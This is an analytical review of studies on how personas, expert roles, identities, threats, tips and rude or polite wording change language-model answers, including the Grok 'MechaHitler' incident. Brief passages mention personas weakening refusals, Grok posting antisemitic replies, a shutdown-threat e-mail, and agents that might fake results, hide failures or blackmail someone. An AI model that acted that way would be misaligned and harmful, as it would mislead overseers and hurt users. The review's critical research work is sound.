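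The account also predicts larger effects in models that developers have trained more heavily to follow system prompts. On MMLU, matching roles lowered Llama's score by 22 points, Qwen's by 2.7 and Mistral's by 1.4. This order fits the prediction, since Llama is the most optimized for system prompts and Mistral's chat template has no default system prompt. On MT-Bench, however, Mistral changed most. Whether the role was in the system prompt or the user's message made little difference to Qwen or to Mixtral, a model related to Mistral. It mattered more for Llama, which seems to have gained more and lost less with the role in the system prompt. These are too few models to separate the effect of this training from the effects of their other differences.

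### What a role changes in longer answers

Many operators assign a role to get a more professional answer, and multiple-choice exams can't measure that. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from real chats in which users had assigned a role. They wrote each request in two versions, with and without the role, and ran both on eight models. A language model then checked the answers against yes-or-no questions written for each task. Adding the role raised expert depth, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 3.24 to 4.20 for Qwen3.5 397B and from 3.45 to 3.83 for GPT-5.4. It stayed at about 3.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers also became slightly less complete.

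One request was for Python code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic method. With "as a data scientist" added, it dealt with the shortage of sepsis cases in the data and warned that the usual aggressive fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. The model must already have learned this, and the role made it more likely to use it.

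Longer answers account for some of the gain. When Ji and colleagues compared only answers of similar length from the Qwen models, the improvement in depth shrank from 0.97 to 0.46. Judges from four model families all rated a sample of Qwen's answers deeper with a role, but Claude Opus 4.8 put the gain at only 0.05. In most of the models, answers with a role also contained slightly more unsupported details, such as statistics and names of institutions, though this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length.

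In the same study, Ji and colleagues found that models given a role were much less likely to follow rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas or an exact number of sentences. The share of requests for which the model obeyed every rule fell in all eight models, by 17 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 30 in Llama 3.3 70B. Adjusting for length barely changed this. Compliance fell more for rules about the whole text, such as forbidden words, than for rules about titles or section labels. All eight models scored between 52% and 60% with a role, although their scores without one ranged from 75% to 89%, so something else in the rewritten requests may have contributed to the drop.

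This result is evidence against the idea that a role activates an instruction-following mode, but the two studies measured different things. Hu and colleagues used a judge that could reward an answer for suitable tone and structure, while Ji and colleagues used a program that only checked whether the model had obeyed the rules. A role may improve tone and structure but make the model worse at obeying rules, because writing like a cardiologist can conflict with the ban on commas.

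A role also tends to make answers harder to read. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 questions to GPT-4o mini and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers on a five-point scale. A simple expert role raised depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. More detailed roles, chosen to fit each question, raised depth to 3.92 but lowered clarity to 4.55 and accuracy to about 4.0.

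Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the request. The detailed roles slightly improved the average score for requests for advice, from 4.38 to 4.40, but lowered it for requests for an explanation, from 4.44 to 4.32. They did best in medicine and psychology, where caution and structure are useful. No role was best in finance, law, science and technology, so "You are a tax lawyer" would probably make an explanation of a deduction more technical but not more correct.

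### The world-class physicist

Suppose an operator writes "You are a world-class physicist" in the system prompt, and a user asks for the half-life of carbon-14. A current model should answer about 5,730 years with or without the role, though with it the model might add something about beta decay. On a harder question, the role could turn a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. On average, expert roles in physics either harmed performance or failed to improve it across the nine models in *Principled Personas*, whereas in history they either helped or did no harm. Adding "world-class" is unlikely to change this, because longer and more flattering descriptions did worse than short labels on MMLU.

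If a user asks for a museum label of exactly four sentences on why the sky is blue, a model without the expert role will probably explain in plain words that air scatters blue light more than red. The role makes the label more likely to mention Rayleigh scattering and its dependence on wavelength, but also more likely to confuse visitors and run to a fifth sentence. The role would be more useful for critiquing a proposed experiment, where depth matters more than easy reading.

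### What developers recommend

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage users to assign roles such as "math teacher" or "tax expert", according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. The article contrasts this advice with *Playing Pretend*, a December 2025 report in the same Wharton series as the test of threats and bribes. According to the report's subtitle, expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. Lennart Meincke, a co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton that people had expected personas to help when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today".

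Assigning an expert role is reasonable for an operator who wants professional vocabulary and more detail, at least with models such as GPT-5.4 that still respond this way, but it is a poor way to get more correct answers. Even the most common role, that of a helpful assistant, seems to do very little. Qwen2.5's default system prompt describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with an empty prompt, the 7B model's average on MT-Bench stayed at 7.56 and its accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.4 points.

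## Unintended effects of assigned roles

A role usually changes a model's answers in ways the prompt doesn't specify, because the model fills in the rest of the character. According to *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), models tend to fall back on a default persona when a description leaves out a trait, and the stereotypes they express differ between models. An operator therefore can't predict a role's other effects from its wording alone.

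### Identities and reasoning scores

The early evidence came from roles that should not have affected the models' answers. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned 19 identities, such as "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican", to four models and tested the models on 24 sets of questions on subjects from math to law. ChatGPT-3.5 scored about a third lower as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 sets.

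When the model was assigned the role of a disabled person, 58% of its errors were refusals to answer, often with an apology that a physically disabled person can't do calculations. Yet when asked directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, the model answered that it doesn't. Post-training had apparently taught the model to reject the stereotype when asked about it, but not to avoid it when playing the role.

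An operator would notice those apologies but not ordinary wrong answers. Gupta and colleagues still found large gaps between identities when they compared only the questions that the model had attempted as both. In college math, for example, the model scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

Part of the effect probably came from how the researchers phrased the roles. One of their three templates asked for responses that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which comes close to asking the model to guess what such a person doesn't know. Simply writing "You are" followed by the role may have a smaller effect. Extra sentences telling the model not to refuse or not to use stereotypes had little or no effect. Changing the role to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions narrowed the gap considerably, but an operator can only do this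 if they know the subject in advance.

GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of the four models, was affected least. Its score fell significantly on at least one question set for 42% of the identities, compared with 80% for ChatGPT-3.5. The 42% may overstate the problem, because 24 tests per identity at the 5% level will often produce a significant drop by chance.

### What persists in newer models

Later studies still find that irrelevant identities change scores, but the direction varies so much that stereotypes explain only some of the changes. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) assigned 23 identities and professions to three models working as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. The largest changes were in a card game. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when it played someone from Africa and rose to 77.0 when it played a white person, which looks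 like a racial stereotype. But Qwen3-235B did worse as a white person than in any of the other five racial and geographic roles, with its score falling from 61.7 to 37.9. A Christian identity lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by over 20 points and slightly raised GPT-4o-mini's. Scores for writing system commands and database queries usually changed by only 2 to 5 points.

The experiment's design makes it hard to tell how much the identities themselves contributed. Cao and colleagues introduced each role in a short exchange that ended with a scripted offer of help from the assistant, but the baseline had no such exchange. GPT-4o-mini's card-game score fell by 7 to 19 points under all six racial and geographic roles, so the exchange itself may have caused some of the drop. An exchange that assigned a neutral role would have settled this.

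Some of the apparent stereotypes also rest on very few tasks. GPT-4o-mini did worse at simulated household chores when assigned the role of a man and better when assigned the role of a non-binary person. All the reported chore scores in the racial comparison are multiples of two, which suggests that there were 50 tasks. If so, each of these gender differences amounts to three tasks. Cao and colleagues report no significance tests.

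Many chat products now put information about the user into the prompt, which can have similar effects even though the model isn't asked to play anyone. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (the lead author is a different Gupta), told two models that they were helping a developer of a given nationality, gender and level of experience. The 18 descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on programming problems by 1.54 points on average. Every description raised GPT-OSS-120B's score, by 3.4% to 5.7%, so the gain probably came from something the descriptions have in common, such as the mention of a developer. The identities had a clearer influence on the tone of the replies, up to 66% of which contained culturally specific greetings.

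None of these studies includes a model released in 2026. For the models they cover, an operator should expect assigning an irrelevant identity to cause some change, but can't predict the direction of that change from human prejudices.

### Hostile replies

Some roles also make a model more abusive. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues told the March 2023 version of ChatGPT to speak exactly like each of 90 personas and then to say something bad about a country, religion, profession or other subject. An automatic scorer rated the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest of five ratings. These averaged 0.11 without a persona and 0.62 for "a bad person", though playing that role roughly means giving toxic replies.

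The results for professions are more surprising, because no prompt described the persona as hostile. Journalists averaged 0.29 and businesspeople 0.15. However, these were named individuals, so the model may have been imitating their public statements rather than a stereotype of their profession. Most of the difference also depended on the hostile request. When the model only had to continue a sentence, journalists scored 0.15, businesspeople 0.11 and the model without a persona 0.09.

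The effect also appears in newer models, but its size varies enormously. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, repeated the test in Chinese on four models with about 1.4 million replies. They divided the toxicity score with a persona by the score without one:

ratio = toxicity with the persona / toxicity without a persona

For strongly negative personas, the ratio was typically between 1 and 1.3 in Tencent's Hunyuan, which refused most often, but exceeded 10 in DeepSeek-V3 in some conditions. Baidu's Ernie had a ratio above 40 for "a dreadful person", mainly because its score without a persona was close to zero. A rise from 0.005 to 0.2 would give the same ratio as a rise from 0.02 to 0.8, although only the reply scoring 0.8 would be severely abusive. Liu and colleagues also found that the models refused more often when playing a woman than a man,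 wherever the difference was significant.

More generally, personas can weaken a model's refusals, although Understanding AI reports that developers have mostly stopped casual users from exploiting this.

### Unconvincing villains

Models that readily produce insults can still be bad at playing villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 model versions play 800 fictional characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each prompt described the model as an expert actor and supplied a character profile and a scene. A language model then looked for lapses in character, rated each from 1 to 5 for severity, and scored the performance as follows:

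score = 5 − 0.5 × total severity − 0.1 × severity of the worst lapse + 0.15 × number of turns

A character with two lapses, rated 2 and 3, in ten turns of dialogue would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Villains scored below paragons by about as much as a character would lose if its worst lapse were one point more severe. Most of the decline came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so selfishness seems to be enough to cause difficulty.

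Yi and colleagues found that models often replace scheming with open aggression. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to get into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match, with open insults from the queen and physical threats from the king, while GLM-4.6, which had the highest score for villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. The toxicity results fit this pattern, since a model can play "a bad person" just by being rude, but has to stay pleasant and dishonest for several turns to play a manipulator.

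Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deception and selfishness. They point out that the Claude models rank much lower for villains than for general conversation, and that negative traits drew larger penalties on average than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But their results for individual traits fit this explanation less well. Among villains, loyalty drew an average penalty of 3.74, compared with 3.39 for manipulativeness and 3.33 for cruelty, and even loyal paragons drew 3.43. It is hard to see why safety training would suppress loyalty. The judge was also a language model and may itself have difficulties with villains. A comparison with base models would test the explanation more directly, but Yi and colleagues tested only chat models.

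Whatever the cause, rewording the role is unlikely to solve the problem. Villains scored about the same whether the prompt said "You are" or "You are playing the role of" the character, and letting the models reason first made the scores slightly worse. An operator who wants a plausible fraudster for staff training should check whether the character deceives anyone, since a menacing tone is easy to produce.

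### Describing a trait and acting on it

A model can also describe itself as having an assigned trait without behaving accordingly. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models an agreeable persona or a self-controlled one. The models filled in standard personality questionnaires and then took a behavioral test. The test for agreeableness measured sycophancy. The model judged a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's contrary opinion and could keep or change its answer. The test for self-control was a gambling game in which the player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carry penalties.

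The researchers then asked how well each result revealed whether the model had been given the persona. They used logistic regression, which produces a coefficient β for each measure:

change in the odds of a persona, per standard deviation = exp(β)

For self-rated agreeableness, β was between about 3.6 and 4.4, depending on how the prompt described the persona, so a rating one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by 37 to 81. For sycophancy, β was between −0.05 and 0.32, so the same increase multiplied the odds by only 0.95 to 1.4. Risk-taking in the card game predicted the self-controlled persona no better than sycophancy predicted the agreeable one.

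The questionnaires also showed changes in traits the researchers hadn't targeted. Models with the self-controlled persona rated themselves as more conscientious, but also less agreeable and less open to experience. In people, self-control usually goes with higher levels of all three traits.

*Bias Runs Deep* found that assigned identities changed test scores, so personas can affect more than talk. Han and colleagues used only two behavioral tests for their personas, and none of their models was a reasoning model. The tests may also be poor measures of these traits in a language model. Even without the special personas, only about 24% of the links between self-rated traits and behavior were significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, which is about what chance would produce. Still, an operator who assigns a cautious persona and then asks the model whether it is cautious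 will learn almost nothing about how it handles risk.

### Simulated people

The gap between self-description and behavior matters most to researchers who use models in place of human subjects. They assign a model the age, sex, politics or ethnicity of a survey respondent, record its answer, and repeat this for thousands of imaginary people, which is much cheaper than a real survey. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reports that early studies reproduced patterns from experiments on people and approximated the answers of some demographic groups. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) describes the survey comparisons as mixed, with models matching some groups better than others.

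Role-played answers may also match real people's on only one kind of question. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) finds that assigned roles produced robust differences in the preferences models stated, but that these differences collapsed on reasoning tasks. A researcher who has checked simulated voters against an opinion poll can't assume that the same simulated people will make realistic mistakes on an exam.

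A model simulating the members of a group can get the group's typical answer right but lose the disagreement within it. Suppose that 60% of a real group supports a policy. If the model gives the most likely answer every time, all its simulated members will support the policy, and the simulation can't be used to study why the other 40% disagree. Work cited in *Two-Faced Social Agents* calls this flattening and finds it systematic.

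Unusual combinations of traits also cause problems. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* cites evidence that models sometimes replace a persona's assigned attitude with one stereotypical of its demographic group. For instance, a model playing a devout Christian who supports abortion rights might drift toward opposing them. Researchers are often most interested in studying people with such unusual combinations of traits.

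If researchers also let the model invent the people, the sample can be badly skewed. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gave models answers to personality tests and had them make up a person to match. GPT-4o made 29% of its people non-binary, and none of the models tested produced any Muslims or Jews. Most models invented populations that leaned centrist or progressive, but 43% of the people invented by one small Llama model were conservative. The choice of model could therefore decide the outcome of a simulated election.

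Newer models don't necessarily show weaker associations between the attributes of the people they invent. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) collected 10,000 invented people from each of 12 models and measured how strongly attributes such as gender and ethnicity predicted others such as occupation and education. The measure, Cramér's V, runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). OpenAI's older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, had the lowest average scores of the model families tested, which included the GPT-5 series. A low score doesn't make a population realistic, though. Ethnicity and occupation are associated in real societies too, so the right target is the real association, which is seldom zero.

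Researchers can avoid a skewed sample by choosing the personas instead of letting the model choose them. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) drew its personas from the demographic distribution of the original human study. This ensures the right demographic mix, but the model still generates the personas' opinions.

### The Grok episode

In July 2025, a few lines of instructions contributed to a public failure of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without any prompting toward Nazi themes. xAI took the bot offline that evening and later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

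According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally restored a set of outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. To find the cause, the company ran experiments that included removing instructions one at a time, and it identified three as responsible. The first was for Grok to be blunt and not "afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the response. The third was to reply "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating what the post had said.

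xAI says these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread, though none of them mentions Jews, Hitler or any extremist view. In effect, they described a persona, a blunt regular on X who matches the mood of the conversation. How such a persona behaves depends on the thread, which the writer of the instructions had never seen. It would be harmless in a thread about gardening, but matching the mood among extremists means agreeing with them.

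xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new system prompt. In a passage quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". That is true in the sense that nobody had retrained the model. But how a model responds to such lines depends on its training, and another model might have reacted to the same instructions with nothing worse than rudeness.

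The episode is good evidence that a short, seemingly innocuous edit can have severe effects, but weaker evidence that these three lines were enough by themselves. xAI's statement includes no figures from its experiments, so outsiders can't tell how often each line led to a hateful reply, or whether all three were necessary. PolitiFact reports that xAI had also updated Grok's public system prompt over the 4 July weekend, and Musk explained the episode on 9 July by saying that Grok had been too compliant with users.

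An earlier change to Grok's prompt had a much more predictable result because it affected the subject it was about. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked results that said Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an xAI cofounder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. The July instructions, by contrast, concerned only tone and style, so someone checking them for dangerous content would have found little to object to.

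Neither incident shows how often small edits go wrong, because edits that cause no trouble don't make the news. A brief test before release might not have caught the July problem. If an instruction produces a hateful reply once in 1,000 posts, an operator who tries it on 100 posts has about a 10% chance of seeing one, while a bot that answers 100,000 posts will produce about 100 hateful replies.

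## How threats and promised rewards affect answers

On average, threatening a language model or promising it money hardly changes how accurately it answers exam questions. Some wordings do affect some models, but the same wording can help one model and hurt another, and the effect can reverse when researchers change the rest of the prompt. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, nevertheless believes that threats work.

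### Where the advice came from

Brin made the claim on the All-In podcast, in *Sergey Brin, Google Co-Founder* (20 May 2025). According to a transcript from The Singju Post, an interviewer said that he got "sassy" with Google's model Gemini and that it seemed to work. Brin replied, without citing measurements, that all models "tend to do better if you threaten them", for instance with physical violence. Search Engine Journal's *Researchers Test If Sergey Brin’s Threat Prompts Improve AI Accuracy* also quotes him on an older habit of threatening to kidnap the model.

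The advice to offer tips began as a joke. eDiscovery Today's *GPT-4 is Getting Lazier* (2023) describes how the programmer Theia Vogel added one of three endings to a request for code, offering no tip, $20 or $200 for a perfect solution. She repeated the experiment five times, and the replies to the $200 offer were 11% longer than average. Her result was about length, not accuracy, but Windows Central reported it under the headline *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*. A later study of 26 prompting strategies attributed an improvement of up to 45% to tips, according to Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses*.

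### EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt

Two academic papers reported that emotional appeals improved models' performance. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a method called EmotionPrompt, which adds encouraging or pressuring sentences to prompts. They used 11 such sentences, including "This is very important to my career", and reported relative improvements of 8% on the simple tasks in Instruction Induction and 115% on harder tasks from BIG-Bench. In *NegativePrompt*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested ten discouraging sentences, with phrases such as "beyond your skill", and reported improvements of 12.89% and 46.25% on the same two sets of tasks.

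All four percentages can be calculated from the papers' main tables, but only by using the best-scoring sentences, which the researchers picked after seeing the results. The 115%, for example, is the average of two relative gains on BIG-Bench, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. The score rose from 10.16 to 11.92, or 17%, with prompts written by people, and from 2.39 to 7.47, or 213%, with prompts written by a program. The 115% therefore comes mostly from a gain of about five points near the bottom of the scale.

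Picking the best of many sentences produces an apparent gain even if none of them works. If 11 useless sentences each had a score with a standard error of 3 points, the best score would on average be nearly 5 points too high. The averages over all the sentences are more informative. On Instruction Induction, with prompts written by people and no worked examples, the average score rose from 51.65 to 51.98 with EmotionPrompt and fell from 56.08 to 54.37 with NegativePrompt. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, lost almost two points with EmotionPrompt.

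The averages did rise when the prompt also contained five worked examples, by 2 points with EmotionPrompt and 4.7 with NegativePrompt. These models may therefore have responded to the added sentences, but not necessarily to their emotional content, because the main comparisons didn't include a neutral sentence of the same length.

### The Wharton test

The Wharton report by Meincke and colleagues tested Brin's claim directly. They used 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Each model answered every question 25 times with no addition and 25 times with each of eight additions:

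- a threat to punch the model
- a threat to kick a puppy
- a threat to report the model to HR
- an e-mail threatening to shut the model down
- a tip of $1,000
- a tip of a trillion dollars
- the sentence about the user's career from EmotionPrompt
- the "mother's cancer" prompt

Meincke and colleagues ran every question 25 times, so each average comes from 4,950 answers for GPQA and 2,500 for MMLU-Pro, enough to detect a change of a few points. They compared eight additions with the baseline in five models, which gives 40 comparisons per question set. About two of these should be significant at the 5% level by chance. They found five significant differences on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. Fourteen of these 15 were in the two Gemini models, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini had any. The effects on GPQA were small. For example, the career sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 4 points.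 Since all eight comparisons for a model share one baseline, an unusually low or high baseline could also make several additions look effective at once.

The "mother's cancer" prompt produced the largest improvement, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by nearly 10 points. That is about seven times the standard error from repeated runs, so run-to-run variation can't explain it. But the test didn't separate the effects of the threat and the reward from those of the rest of the prompt. The simpler threats and tips produced no comparable gain, so probably neither the threat nor the money was enough by itself.

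The shutdown e-mail lowered accuracy the most. In it, "Dan" asks "Ethan" to submit the question to a language model and says that the model must be replaced unless it answers correctly in all 100 trials. With this e-mail, Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly worse on GPQA, and both Gemini models did much worse on MMLU-Pro. The researchers read the replies and found that the models had often discussed the e-mail instead of answering the question.

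All of these additions were in the user's message, and the system prompt was the same neutral line throughout. Search Engine Journal lists the e-mail and the cancer story as text placed before the question, and the other six as text placed after it. An operator who puts a threat in the system prompt is relying on this evidence, but the threat could work differently there, because it would come before every question in the conversation and be marked as a system message.

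### Large swings on single questions

The averages could hide large effects that cancel out. Meincke and colleagues report that the additions changed accuracy on single GPQA questions by between −28 and +36 points, and on single MMLU-Pro questions by between −35 and +28. Search Engine Journal summarized the findings by saying that threatening a model "sometimes works". But chance alone could produce swings of this size, as some arithmetic based on the study's design shows. (The figures that follow are not from the Wharton report.)

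Suppose a model gets a question right half the time and an added threat has no effect. With 25 runs per prompt, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of about 14 points, so a gain of 36 points is about 2.5 standard errors. In one comparison chosen in advance, a gain at least this large would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. But there are 198 × 8 × 5 = 7,920 possible comparisons on GPQA alone. If every question had a 50% success rate, chance would produce about 60 such gains and as many losses. In practice, models get many questions almost always right or almost always wrong, and those scores vary much less. If only a tenth of the comparisons involved a success rate near 50%, chance would still produce about six gains this large.

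Researchers can allow for making many comparisons with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 7,920 comparisons, a difference on a question the model answers correctly half the time would have to be about 64 percentage points to be significant, far larger than any of the reported swings. Wharton's web summary of the study mentions no such correction for the single questions or the 15 significant averages. With 25 runs per prompt, every difference should be a multiple of 4 points, so the reported −35 may mean that some runs are missing.

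Wording can still have real effects on single questions, as the earlier Wharton comparison of "Please" with "I order you to" showed. One could test this for threats by taking the questions with the largest swings and running each prompt on them another 100 times. Real effects would recur, while most swings due to chance would disappear.

Search Engine Journal quotes the Wharton researchers' advice that trying several prompts may still be worthwhile for a specific problem. An operator who tries this should retest the best-scoring prompt on new runs, because the highest score among nine prompts usually overstates how well that prompt works.

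### Payment, guilt and feelings

Later studies have also found that promising payment does little to improve accuracy. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compared answers with and without a promise of money, both under ordinary instructions and with a human persona. Accuracy was slightly higher with the promise, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A model may nevertheless describe itself as more motivated. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Mistral 7B rated its own motivation before a task at 81.0 without any incentive, 85.0 with a promise of money, 89.2 with a threatened loss of money and 89.8 with an appeal to guilt. Its performance score fell slightly but significantly, from 5.11 without an incentive to 5.01 with the promised money. Guilt and the threatened loss did not significantly change the score. As in the personality tests of Han and colleagues,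 the model's self-description changed without a matching change in behavior.

Expressing emotion in a prompt had similarly small effects. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short sentences expressing a user's emotion, such as anger, fear or happiness, before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The largest were on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Changing "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little further difference on medical questions.

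On a set of grade-school math problems, the emotional sentences changed the accuracy of four models by at most 1.8 points, wherever the researchers placed them. Paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network to choose one of six emotions for each question before the main model answered it. This gave modest gains and worked better than using the same emotion for every question, so they argue that the differences between questions are not just noise. But they didn't train a similar network to choose among six unemotional sentences, so the gains could come from matching slightly different wording to each question, whether or not the wording is emotional.

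### Rude and polite prompts

The claim that rudeness improves accuracy rests largely on a study of 50 questions. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that GPT-4o answered 80.8% correctly with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" The gap, equal to two questions, was statistically significant over ten runs, but repeating the same 50 questions can't show whether the result applies to other questions. ChatGPT wrote the questions and the answer key.

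Much of the effect disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar ran the test again in February 2026. In a paper from that year, also called *Mind Your Tone*, they report that GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts and 82.6% with very rude ones. Neutral prompts, which had been in the middle, now scored lowest.

Larger tests don't show a general benefit from rudeness either. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same kind of wording on 1,446 questions in six subjects. Very rude prompts significantly lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was largely unaffected. Most of the differences were no longer significant when the subjects within each field were combined.

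Dobariya and Kumar, who ran the 50-question study, also tested threats in two experiments whose results almost contradict each other. In the May 2026 paper, they used 570 questions from MMLU and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you". In July, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) again used 570 MMLU questions and the same four models, with a threat to wipe and permanently terminate the model's environment. The table shows the percentage accuracy with the neutral prompt and the change in percentage points with the threat.

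| Model | May: neutral | May: effect of threat | July: neutral | July: effect of threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | −2.0 | 87.8 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4 | −11.1 | 86.4 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4 | +1.3 | 90.1 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9 | −6.7 | 88.2 | −1.2 |

In July, the effect changed direction in three of the four models, and the 11-point loss in GPT-5-nano disappeared. All four May differences were significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, so run-to-run variation probably doesn't explain the change. The July experiment used a system prompt that told the model to reason step by step, whereas the May prompts apparently asked for a letter without an explanation. The wording of the threats and the neutral prompt also differed, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. The step-by-step instruction is a plausible candidate, because three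 of the models scored higher in July with every tone, by as much as 26 points. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had already scored about 90% in May and did slightly worse in July with every tone except neutral.

All these models, like those tested by Zhao and colleagues, date from 2025 or earlier. The results also come from multiple-choice exams, so they can't show whether threats lead an AI agent to cheat or blackmail someone.

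### Why a threat might change an answer

Distraction is the best-documented mechanism, because the Wharton researchers saw it in the replies to the shutdown e-mail. Extra text alone doesn't seem to cause it, since the emotional sentences in the math test did little harm. The e-mail also gives the model something else to respond to. It contains its own request and is addressed to somebody else, so a comment on Dan's plan is a natural continuation, whereas a threat to kick a puppy doesn't call for a separate reply in the same way.

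A threat may also change an answer because of the kinds of text in which threats usually appear. If a model treats a prompt as evidence about the document it is continuing, a threat makes some continuations more likely, but it is hard to say which. People in stories may take more care when threatened, or they may panic. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied 777,453 real English conversations from 2023 and found that users were more likely to become hostile just after the assistant had apologized. A model trained on such conversations could learn that hostile messages tend to follow bad answers. Nobody has shown that this lowers accuracy, and the inconsistent results for rude prompts give little support to the idea.

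Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone directs a model into different modes of reasoning. On their account, a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason harder, while GPT-5-nano treats it as a possible attack and directs its effort to safety checks. They call these modes speculative, and their July results count against the explanation. A threat of permanent termination should have triggered the same safety checks in GPT-5-nano, but its accuracy rose slightly.

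There is more evidence for changes in length and format. *Artificial Effort* argues that a model has no effort to adjust, because every query starts a fixed computation regardless of any payment the prompt mentions. That is true of each token, but a longer answer takes more computation because every additional token requires another pass through the model. Kumar and Dobariya found that average answer length varied by 13% to 44% between tones, depending on the model, while accuracy varied by less than 3 points.

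A longer answer can include a check that a shorter one skips. On one physics question about a launch from a moving truck, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite applied a standard formula in a 435-token response to the rude prompt and got the answer wrong. With the neutral prompt, it worked through the calculus in 10,358 tokens and got it right. Of the 570 questions, the model got 25 right only with the neutral prompt. The overall gap was 17 questions, so it must have got about eight right only with the rude prompt.

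Length doesn't explain every difference in accuracy, though. The rude prompt made this model's answers 35% longer on average than the neutral one did, but they were still less accurate. Extra length can also make an answer look better without making it more correct, as in the early tests of tipping. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that threats may improve performance under some conditions, and looks for gains in analytical depth and comprehensiveness across ten professional fields. Any such gains would need to be adjusted for length. In the study by Ji and colleagues, that adjustment halved the benefit of expert roles.

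In the July experiment, some of the apparent effect of tone probably comes from the model following different instructions. The rude prompt told the model not to "give any extra text", and GPT-4o's answers were 17% shorter than with the neutral prompt. The very rude prompt banned "useless commentary", and the threatening prompt demanded an instant answer, while the polite prompt asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. Testing a polite request for brevity and an insult that doesn't mention length would show how much of the difference comes from tone.

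## How threatening situations affect the conduct of AI agents

Threats hardly change how well models answer exam questions, but an exam gives a model few ways to misbehave. An agent with tools such as e-mail or a file system can fake a result, hide a failure or pressure someone, none of which a test of accuracy would detect.

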